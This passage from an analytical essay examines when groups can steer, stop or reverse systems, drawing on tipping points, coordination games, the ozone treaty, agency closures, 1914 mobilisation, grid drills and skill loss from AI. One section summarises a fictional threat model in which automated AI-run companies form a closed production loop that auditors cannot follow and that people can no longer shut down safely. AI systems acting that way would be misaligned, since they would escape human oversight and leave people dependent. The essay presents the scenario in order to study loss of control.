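Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed a more general warning sign in *Nature* in 2009. Many systems take longer to recover from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, a pattern known as critical slowing down. An observer can detect it by tracking how long disturbances take to fade, without knowing the mechanism.

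Suppose a share r of any deviation is left after each period, and random shocks of the same average size keep arriving:

next deviation = r × present deviation + new shock

| r | Periods until half the deviation is gone | Variance of the outcome (variance of one shock = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

At r = 1 deviations never fade, and above 1 they grow, as in the earlier example with r = 1.2. As r rises toward the tipping point at 1, each reading resembles the last more closely (the correlation between successive readings is r) and the swings get wider. The correlation and the size of the swings are both easy to calculate from a record of the outcome.

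*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls such signals universal and says that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all had recognisable precursors. But it lists "often decreasing or stable volatility" among these precursors, whereas the theory predicts wider swings.

Picking four famous crashes also invites an objection Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings made in 2012. Researchers usually start with systems they know collapsed and look for warnings in the preceding data. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could collapse only by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and selected the ones that did. The usual statistics gave false warnings unusually often in this group, because a system that collapses by chance has usually drifted a long way first, and a long drift looks like slow recovery.

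Even without this bias, a signal that precedes most crashes may be a poor predictor of the next one. Suppose a market crashes in one year out of 100, and the signal appears before 80% of crashes but also in 20% of calm years. Then only about 4% of signals are followed by a crash. A study of crashes alone could estimate the 80% but not the 4%, because it would have no data on calm years.

Recent tests on financial data are discouraging. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) measured correlation and variance in small investors' orders over rolling 20-day windows to test whether they predicted when large investors' trades would start to move prices the wrong way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the warnings scored between 0.504 and 0.560. The paper suggests that herding starts too abruptly for a warning to build up. The short windows may also have contributed to the low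 scores, because a correlation estimated from 20 days is typically off by about 0.2, enough to hide a considerable slowdown. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) found that the signals differed across seven cascades of forced selling in cryptocurrency futures.

One result from education is more hopeful. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports signals in individual students' data well before they drop out. To be useful to a college, the signals would also have to be rare among students who stay.

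Recovery speed can also mislead when someone is actively controlling the system. The controller removes deviations that would otherwise have lingered, so the outcome can seem to recover quickly even though the system would run away without help. For the pound in September 1992, any slowing would have appeared in how long each round of intervention kept the pressure off, not in the exchange rate.

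### Why a runaway is not the same as lost control

The system with 20% growth would run away if left alone, but a controller that acts promptly can hold it on target if it is still inside the safe set. Many aircraft and most banks depend on someone or something doing this constantly.

Runaway feedback can sometimes be stopped even when it is well under way. Hungary's inflation after the Second World War averaged 19,800% a month in Cagan's data, and it ended in 1946 with a new currency. Kiguel, drawing on studies of central Europe in the 1920s and Bolivia in the 1980s, thinks cutting the budget deficit was probably the most important step. In most cases governments eliminated the deficit outright. They also reformed their currencies and fixed their exchange rates. Once people expected prices to stay stable, they were willing to hold money again, which helped bring inflation down through the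 same feedback loop that had raised it.

According to QuantEcon, German officials insisted during the hyperinflation that they were printing money in response to rising prices, not causing them. In a feedback loop, printing money can be both a response to rising prices and a cause of them. The officials would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could be done, because the government could still break the loop by printing less.

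Whether it could have done so alone is less certain. Thomas Sargent's study of four hyperinflations after the First World War attributes their end to reforms that made central banks independent of their treasuries. Steinbaum argues in *The End of One Big Inflation* that they ended instead when the League of Nations lifted open-ended demands for reparations. James notes in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* that ending inflation usually meant giving up some sovereignty and brought recession and unemployment. If Steinbaum is right, these governments may have lost control of their prices, while they and their creditors together had latent control all along.

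People can also lack control of a system that has no runaway feedback. In Richardson's model of a stable arms race, each country's arms level settles at 10, and a country that scraps half its weapons gradually rearms to 10. A government that wanted a lower level would be working against correcting feedback. Its rival would also have to change course, so this is partly a bargaining problem.

An agency can behave the same way. Suppose it decides 40% of benefit claims late, and a minister's campaign cuts this to 30%. If staff then drift back to their old routines and the gap to 40% halves every three months, the figure will be above 39% again within a year. Scheffer's test would show quick recovery and no sign of a tipping point, because the campaign is one of the shocks the agency recovers from.

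## When a group could steer but cannot act together

Two governments in an arms race may both want fewer weapons, and nothing physical stops them from scrapping half their arsenals. Someone who says that nobody can steer the race could mean that no set of governments has actions that would end it, or that some set does but cannot agree to use them. If no such actions exist, someone has to make them possible, for example by building a faster switch or a better sensor. If they exist but nobody will go first, the remedy is a treaty, a law or a contract.

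### What a coalition can secure

Game theorists call a coalition effective for a set of outcomes if its members can guarantee one of those outcomes whatever everyone else does. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg used this idea to study voting in committees in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982). In a committee of five that decides by majority, the coalitions effective for passing a motion are those with at least three members.

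Suppose two firms are developing a risky product, and each can slow down or race. The table gives one firm's payoff.

| | The other firm slows | The other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| This firm slows | 4 | 0 |
| This firm races | 5 | 1 |

Each firm gets one unit more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. Together they can ensure that both slow down, but neither can ensure it alone because the other can still race.

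Wang argues in *Beyond Ability* (2026) that logicians have blurred this last point by treating inability as a single condition. A coalition that cannot bring something about may still be able to prevent it, as each firm can here. Wang reserves the term "full inability" for a coalition that can do neither. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Neither player alone can make the coins match or prevent them from matching, though together they can do either. A firm that says it is powerless over a slowdown is in a stronger position than these players, because it can block one.

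Now suppose someone fines each firm 2 units for racing. Racing then yields 3 or −1, while slowing still yields 4 or 0, so slowing is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 would work if inspectors caught every offender. If they catch only some, a fine of 2 works when the chance of being caught is above 50%.

A government that imposes this fine is still not effective for the slowdown, because a firm could pay and race anyway. To be effective, a coalition must be able to secure the result even against opponents who would hurt themselves to spoil it. A claim of control can instead rest on people's predictable reactions, such as those a central bank expects from borrowers. Passing the test of effectivity therefore proves that a coalition can steer, but a coalition that fails it may still be able to.

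The harder problem is who can impose the fine. One government can impose it if both firms are in its territory, but if they are in different countries, the two governments may face the same table as the firms. The firms could also sign a contract with a penalty clause, provided a court would enforce it.

The two firms might keep an agreement to slow down without a court if they face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month, and each slows down until it sees the other race, then races for good. A firm that breaks the agreement earns 5 a month instead of 4 until the other responds, and 1 a month after that. If each firm values next month's profit at 90% of this month's, the agreement holds as long as neither can race undetected for more than 13 months. The threat of retaliation won't deter a firm that could win the whole market permanently by racing for a few months.

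### Pastures and fishing grounds

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 1.5 worth of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, 0.15, so adds the cow. When all ten do this, each gains 1 but loses 1.5. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and many readers concluded that only the state or private ownership could save a commons.

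*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, collects cases in which people governed their use of a shared resource themselves, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines offenders and keeps half the money. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers draw lots each September for named fishing spots. Each boat then moves one spot along every day, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because anyone who takes a good spot out of turn meets the boat that was due there.

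The long-lived groups Ostrom studied had clear membership, rules suited to local conditions, a say in changing those rules, and monitors who answered to the users. Penalties started small, and the national government let the arrangements stand. Around Bodrum, in Turkey, the fishing fleet grew, groups with different kinds of boats competed, and nobody established effective rules. Ostrom's long-lived cases show that self-government is possible, but she chose them partly because they had lasted, so they can't show how often it succeeds.

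Experiments help here because the experimenter decides which groups get which rules. In 1992 Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people draw on a shared resource. Groups that couldn't talk got about 21% of the best possible return. Groups that had fines but couldn't talk got 9% after deducting the costs of the fines. Groups that could talk repeatedly got 73%, although nothing bound them to their promises, and groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines got 90%. These results count against the idea that only an outsider can impose fines, although eight people in a laboratory have far less at stake than rival companies or states.

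### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The gases mix around the world, so no country could protect the layer alone, and no international body had authority over their production. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

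Governments created a controller with the Montreal Protocol, which they agreed in September 1987. Several of its features address problems that also appear in the firms example:

| Feature | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The treaty took effect only after 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it | Nobody wants to slow down alone |
| Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty | Production could move to a country that hadn't joined |
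| Developing countries got about ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund to cover their costs | Countries that had used few CFCs had little reason to join |
| A large enough majority can speed up cuts in chemicals already covered, without a new treaty | One objector could block every change |

The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 20th century. Members later agreed to phase them out completely by 1996, or by 2010 in developing countries. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by almost 99%. Because CFCs last for decades in the air, scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

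Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The treaty's members took more than five years to find the violation, but they then corrected it.

The ozone case was easier than the firms example. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from the cuts even if it made them alone, so it did not face the choice in the table. We can't tell how much the trade ban contributed, because almost every country joined and members rarely had to use the ban.

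### Vetoes

If every tightening had needed every country's consent, each country would have had a veto. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A British government with a single-party majority has one veto player, while coalitions, federations and presidential systems usually have several. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their views move further apart.

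Suppose a country spends 5 billion a year on flood defences, and each party will accept any change that brings spending closer to its own ideal. A party whose ideal is 6 billion accepts anything between 5 and 7. Its coalition partner, whose ideal is 9, accepts anything between 5 and 13, so the two can agree to raise spending to any level up to 7. Adding a third partner whose ideal is 8 changes nothing, because it would accept all of those increases too. If the third partner's ideal is 4 instead, it accepts only cuts, so the three cannot agree on any change. The number of parties with a veto is therefore not enough to show whether a group can act, since one party whose ideal is far from the others' can limit change more than several with similar ideals.

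Tsebelis also finds that change is harder when each veto player is internally united, because a party whose members disagree is more likely to contain a majority for some proposal. *Veto Players*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, points out that the basic theory leaves out the order in which people make and answer proposals, so it shows which changes everyone could accept but not how long it would take them to agree on one.

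An outcome can stay under control even when policy is deadlocked. For example, unemployment benefits that rise automatically in a recession keep working while parliament argues. But in the earlier example, where the outcome drifts 20% further from its target each period, leaving policy unchanged would soon take the system out of its safe set.

### Power and luck

A group may appear to be steering when it is only getting what it wants. *Power and luck* quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who defined power as the ability to "change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction one desires. Barry contrasted this with luck, which is getting the desired outcome without having to bring it about.

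Suppose all five members of a committee vote by tossing a coin. On average, a member gets the result she voted for in 11 votes out of 16. In five of those, the others would have given her that result anyway, so her vote decides only six. Her 69% success rate therefore greatly overstates her power.

Tenants whose rents fall during a building boom are lucky in Barry's sense, even if they could never have organised a rent strike. Keith Dowding extended the idea to groups that regularly do well because of how society works. His *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* discusses how powerlessness depends on collective action problems. *Power and luck* objects that calling such advantages luck explains nothing and takes the politics out of them. It also objects to limiting power to deliberate intervention.

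Barry's distinction is the right one for judging control, because a control claim is about what someone could secure. The objection matters when an observer asks why a group can't act together. If an employer forbids its staff to organise, their failure to agree is partly the result of the employer's power. An observer should check whether anyone is working to keep the group divided.

### The dispute over pacing AI

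A group that puts off acting together may later find that acting together is no longer enough. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a fictional story. Companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they are faster. Eventually those in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, in a closed loop the paper calls a "production web".

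In the scenario Critch and Russell describe, people benefit at first and cannot agree on when or how much to slow the process down. Auditors learn little, because the companies leave few records that humans can follow. By the time everyone accepts that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs. Even the best ending, an organised shutdown, brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

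Critch and Russell use the story to illustrate a type of risk and do not estimate how likely it is. The story suggests measuring the share of automated companies' purchases that still comes from companies that employ people. As that share falls, governments lose ways to put pressure on the loop, and stopping it takes a larger coalition.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies described their own position in similar terms. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,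 and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies using the economists' term for the situation in the firms table. The term fits only if the companies would rather all slow down than all race. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which is some evidence that they would, though an endorsement requires little of a company. Axios also notes that American companies and officials fear losing ground to China.

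Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with. If he is right, two governments could steer together but have not agreed to do so. Another signatory, Geoff Penington, expects antitrust problems, because competition law may treat rivals who agree to slow down as a cartel. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wants the capacity to verify an international agreement. The firms example suggests this is essential, since a threat to retaliate is weaker when racing can go undetected.

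Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long hoped that companies would compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. In the firms example, a reward of more than 1 for slowing would work as well as a fine. But Amodei now wants a law, which suggests he doesn't expect such rewards to be enough. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

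The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that outside monitors alone would not make up for the lack of a fine. He points out that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In a companion article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

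David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that makers of small custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large companies can. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

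Sacks raises a real problem, but his objection doesn't show that the companies could slow down without a law. A law can both solve a coordination problem and protect the largest companies. Exempting small developers would help test the companies' motives, because those that wanted the law mainly to keep out competitors would have less reason to support it. But the exemption could leave a gap, since safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and customise.

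### Measuring the ability to act together

Four measurements can help an observer judge a group that might be able to steer an outcome:

| Measurement | How to make it | When it threatens control |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient coalition | Add actors until their joint action would keep the outcome in range, allowing for how outsiders respond | It includes actors with no way of making a deal |
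| Number of vetoes | List everyone whose consent a decision needs, and the changes each would accept | No change that would work is acceptable to all of them |
| Time to agreement | Time past agreements from the first credible warning to the first binding rule | It exceeds the time left before the system leaves its safe set |
| Compliance after agreement | Compare members' reports with an independent source | Violations are large enough to push the outcome out of range |

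Outsiders' responses can change the first measurement. Suppose five firms produce 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of a pollutant, and total output must fall by half. The two largest could achieve this by stopping, since they produce 65% between them. But if the other firms replace half of whatever the coalition cuts, the total falls by only 32.5%. Even the four largest would achieve only 46%, so the coalition needs all five. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made this kind of replacement harder.

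Governments took 13 years from the first warning about the ozone layer to reach agreement, or two and a half years from the framework treaty of 1985. These times are only a rough guide to how long the next negotiation will take. Governments may move faster after a visible disaster, and timing only successful negotiations leaves out those that never ended.

### Whether failed coordination is loss of control

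Chin and colleagues would often say that a group that could steer but cannot act together has lost control. They count a government too deadlocked to pass any bill as having lost the ability to set goals, and one deadlocked over a single question as having lost it in that area. This is reasonable for a parliament, which exists to make decisions. A parliament that used to pass a budget every year and no longer can has lost an ability, even if its members could still vote for a budget tomorrow.

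"Lost control" fits less well when the group has never been able to decide anything. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no defined locus of authority. The countries of 1974 had not lost control of the ozone layer, because they had never had it. Companies and governments probably haven't lost control of the pace of AI development either, since nobody has identified a time when they could set it together. It is more accurate to say they have not yet established control.

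A group's latent control depends on its members having a usable way to reach a binding agreement in time. If competition law forbids AI companies to agree on a slowdown, they don't have latent control over their joint pace. Congress may have latent control over the American companies, because it can change the law or impose a fine itself.

Sometimes the public is better off when a group cannot act together. Cement producers could raise prices by jointly cutting output, and competition law exists largely to stop this kind of coordination. When the producers fail to coordinate, they don't control the price, which helps a government that wants to keep cement cheap.

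## Whether the system can be stopped, reversed or replaced

Stopping a system, reversing what it has done and replacing what it provides are separate abilities. Countries in the Montreal Protocol have almost stopped using the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the layer will take decades to recover. People kept their refrigerators because manufacturers switched to other gases. The table gives a measure for each ability, with illustrative figures for a country's card payment network.

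| Ability | Measure | Card payment network |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Time from the order to the halt | 10 minutes |
| Return to an earlier condition | Time and cost to restore it | Three years and 2 billion, mostly to reopen bank branches and cash depots |
| Replace the system's function | Share of the function that a tested substitute can carry | 30% of sales, using the remaining cash and offline card terminals |

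This government can switch the network off at any time, but shops would then lose 70% of their sales. If the control claim allows a loss of no more than half, switching the network off would exceed that limit. Reversing a system's effects can also be much harder than stopping it. Australia's government stopped Robodebt's unlawful averaging with one announcement, but then had to repay hundreds of thousands of people.

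Restoration time matters most when people cannot do without the system for long. After the midday blackout of April 2025, Spain's operators did not finish restoring the main grid until about four the next morning. A hospital with eight hours of generator fuel would have run out before then. The stalled aircraft in the simulator had a similar limit, because it could recover only if it had enough height.

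### Why systems become harder to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people know little early on because new technologies are still changing and their effects appear only once they are widely used. If the cost of replacing a technology doubles every two years and its harms take ten years to appear, waiting for the evidence multiplies the cost by 32.

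Collingridge thought an established technology could still be controlled, though control would be "costly and slow", and he proposed several remedies. Governments can keep more than one technology available, prefer many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure, and choose technologies that still perform acceptably when someone has made a mistake. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect this part of his work.

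The American historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of large systems to keep going in the same direction as they gather equipment, trained people and organisations with a stake in them. During the First World War the German company BASF built huge plants to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the war its engineers looked for other uses for their skills, and moved on to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without state support, which the Nazi government agreed to provide in 1933. Hughes thought momentum could be overcome, and pointed to American carmakers, who turned to smaller cars in the 1970s when pressure acted on many parts of their industry at once.

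As a system gains momentum, changing it costs more. Suppose engineers estimated the cost of returning to cash at 0.5 billion in 2020, 1 billion in 2023 and 2 billion in 2026, and the control claim allows up to 3 billion. If the cost keeps doubling every three years, it will pass that limit about 21 months after the 2026 estimate, and the government will no longer be able to afford to go back.

To show that a system with momentum has become irreversible, an observer would have to estimate the money and effort needed for the easiest way to reverse it, including gradual ways, and find that they exceed the limit. A full-effort attempt that failed would be stronger evidence. Some losses can't be reversed with any amount of money or effort, such as the extinction of a species or the loss of a craft whose last practitioner left no record. A system's long survival is weak evidence that it is irreversible,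 because perhaps nobody has seriously tried to end it.

### How often governments close agencies

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) tested the common belief that government agencies never die and found few terminations in the United States. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found far more.

| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 421 agencies within executive departments that existed in 1923, 1973 or both | 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, from the government's own manual |
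| Terminations | 27 | 251 |
| Share terminated | 6% of the whole sample, or 15% of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923 | 59% |
| Approximate chance of termination per year | 0.3% | 3.8% |

Lewis prints his share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Much of the gap comes from the way Kaufman drew his sample. He compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so an agency that Congress created in 1933 and closed in 1943 would not appear. The agencies he found only in 1973 could not count as terminated, which makes 15% a fairer summary of his results than 6%. He also looked only inside executive departments, where agencies may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

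*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) finds that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after its creation. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation, whereas many of those on Kaufman's 1923 list had probably already survived the years of highest risk.

Kaufman and Lewis also defined termination differently. Kaufman treated an agency as alive as long as its staff remained a distinct unit, even if their tasks changed. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count agencies that only changed their names or moved intact into a larger agency.

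Lewis's figure therefore overstates how often the government stops doing something. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining work. Lewis notes that the functions of a "terminated" agency usually continue in this way. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed the same year, was unusual because most of its functions ended too.

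He also found that agencies were more likely to end after their political opponents gained power. This suggests that many survive because nobody in power wants to close them, rather than because nobody can. Measuring the ability to close agencies would require knowing how many serious attempts succeed, and neither study counts attempts.

### Germany on 1 August 1914

Officials sometimes say that a system cannot be stopped or redirected. On 1 August 1914 the German ambassador in London mistakenly reported that Britain would guarantee France's neutrality. Germany was mobilising under a plan that sent seven of its eight armies against France first. Kaiser Wilhelm II, relieved that he might have to fight only Russia, told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to march the whole army east. According to HistoryNet, Moltke answered that "it cannot be done", because nobody could improvise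 the deployment of millions and the existing arrangements had taken a year to complete.

It was a huge task, since each army corps needed 280 trains. But Moltke did not consult General Hermann von Staab, the head of the railway department, whose staff practised rerouting trains every year. Staab heard about the exchange only after the war and was outraged. In 1925 he published a book arguing that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east within 10 days.

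Both men could have been right, because the Kaiser had asked to send the whole army east, while Staab's plan would have sent four armies and left three facing France. Staab also had his department's reputation to defend, and by 1925 nobody could test his timetable.

HistoryNet adds that Moltke had a carefully prepared plan for an eastern attack and didn't mention it. But Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, writes that Moltke had cancelled the eastern deployment plan in 1913, which in effect meant Germany couldn't fight Russia without fighting France first. Stein's account is probably more reliable, since it appears in a specialist encyclopedia. It implies that Germany gave up its prepared alternative a year before the crisis. Germany's political leaders had approved the army's operational planning, so they share responsibility for the lack of a current alternative.

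That evening the Kaiser could apparently still delay the advance in the west, whether or not he could have sent the army east. He insisted that the army stay out of Luxembourg, its first objective, until he had a telegram from King George V. When the telegram revealed the misunderstanding, he told Moltke to do as he wanted (Historydraft's *Wrong Information*). This counts against the stronger claim in *Railroads During Mobilization* that the timetable, once running, took all control away from the Kaiser and his chancellor.

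Historians still disagree about how far such timetables caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor called it a "war by timetable". In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed the politicians. He points out that the continental governments gave little thought to what a settlement might contain. Copeland, who disagrees with him on much else, argues that Germany's leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. If so, they didn't want to stop the mobilisation, and the outbreak of war is poor evidence that they couldn't have stopped it.

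A current timetable for the eastern deployment, checked by the railway staff, would have been much better evidence than Moltke's answer or Staab's book, and an exercise with real trains would have been better still. Officials who say something is impossible may be defending their own plan, or may not have asked the person who would know.

Whether a system can be stopped also depends on who is supposed to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state that voluntary industry pauses cannot change the race for military advantage through AI. They also think a government could fairly easily sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. Both claims can be true, because companies may be unable to end the race by agreement even if a government can halt one project by force. Quoting only the first claim could give the impression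 that nobody can stop even a single project.

### Drills

The most direct evidence that people can stop or replace a system is that they have recently done it. They can get this evidence from a drill, without waiting for a disaster.

Restarting a grid after a blackout is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. A few can start on their own, using batteries, a diesel generator or falling water. Operators use one of these stations to energise a dead line, start a larger station through that line, and reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance. European rules require stations that offer this service to test it at least every three years. The test usually covers only one station and perhaps a nearby line, because testing a full restart would require blacking out the whole country.

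If restarting a region takes five successive steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole sequence has a 77% chance of working. A restart plan can therefore be weak even when individual stations pass their tests. In a real blackout, the telephones may also have failed, and the same fault may have damaged several stations.

Switching to manual operation tests whether people can replace a machine. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. Their recovery shows that a drill should check whether enough people know the equipment and whether the switches still work without a computer.

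In a failover exercise, engineers turn off a working computer or data centre to see whether a backup takes over. Netflix has done this since about 2011 with a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Frequent tests give much firmer evidence than occasional ones. After ten passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a procedure that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing ten tests in a row. After 300 passes in a row, that upper limit falls to 1%. A power station that tests its restart every three years needs about 30 years to complete ten tests.

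A drill can also be too short to show the effects of a long outage. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day. Its software can decide 1,100 a day, and its staff can decide 300 by hand. A one-day manual drill would leave 700 claims waiting, which the office could clear within a week once the software was back. A month without the software would leave 21,000 waiting, and clearing them would take seven months.

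A passed drill proves that particular people could perform a particular procedure on that day, for the length of the drill. It is weak evidence that they could do so in harsher conditions, and it goes out of date as staff leave. An observer can usually learn more from a failed drill, because most drills are easier than the emergency they imitate.

### Dependence and lost skill

People who rely on a machine may get worse at doing its work themselves, so manual work can become a worse substitute even while every machine runs perfectly. An observer can measure this decline by comparing how well people do the work unassisted before and after they start using the machine.

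In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how well doctors at four Polish centres spotted growths during colonoscopies without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI to help them. In the three months before, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a relative fall of 21%. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the fall can't be explained by beginners failing to learn.

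The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Even with AI, doctors in that period found growths in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before they started using it, so something other than lost skill probably contributed too.

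Experiments with students and programmers have better comparison groups, but they measure failure to learn a skill rather than loss of one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some secondary school students use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. They scored 17% lower on unassisted exams than those who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without.

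*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that pilots retained their hand-flying skills well but lost some of the mental skills that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their situation. A drill that tested only whether pilots could handle the controls would miss this loss.

### A model of skill collapse

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model to ask whether lost skill could become self-reinforcing. H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

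change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People learn by practising, at a rate α, and learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β as they delegate more. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets people with no skill start to learn. Delegation grows when the AI is better than people (with strength γ) and when others delegate (with strength δ).

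Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's capability was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and below 0.05 at 0.95. They call this the enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves its users much less able. They treat 0.85 as a critical threshold because skill falls most steeply near it.

The threshold comes from the simulation, not directly from the equations. In the equations alone, a population with full skill and no delegation remains stable at any capability below 1, but in the simulation, chance pushes some people into dependence earlier. The simulation also assumes that AI can do 70% of tasks, that it is unavailable 5% of the time, and that newcomers start with the population's average skill. When Park and colleagues varied their settings, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92.

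If people in a fully dependent society stopped delegating altogether, the paper's equation would bring them from no skill to half of full skill in about 4.6/α. The paper also concludes that recovery would be almost impossible, but it bases this on a recovery time of roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is more than 20 times longer and ignores the way skill builds on itself as it returns. In the paper's own tests, raising ε 25-fold shortened recovery only 2.8-fold, not 25-fold as that formula implies. In this model, the greater obstacle to recovery is that people go on delegating while the AI is available.

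The evidence for the model is weak. In each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate to match a single observed decline, so the match was guaranteed. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% fall in average skill. The model also fits mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but internet use served as a proxy for delegation, and other changes in schools could have produced the same pattern. None of this evidence tests the threshold, which Park and colleagues describe as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

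Researchers could test this model by tracking how well people work without AI. Park and colleagues measure an AI's capability by dividing its scores on professional exams and similar benchmarks by those of human experts. On that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the measure and the model's threshold are right, people's skill without AI should eventually fall abruptly in the occupations that delegate most to it, and recover slowly when they stop using it. A gradual decline with a quick recovery would be evidence against the model.

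The simulations also suggest that practice helps. With AI capability at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is full skill. Raising it above 0.5 required people to do 40% of tasks without AI. The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. If airlines record how well pilots do on these occasions, they can find out whether skill is falling without relying on simulations.

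## Measuring human control where AI makes the decisions
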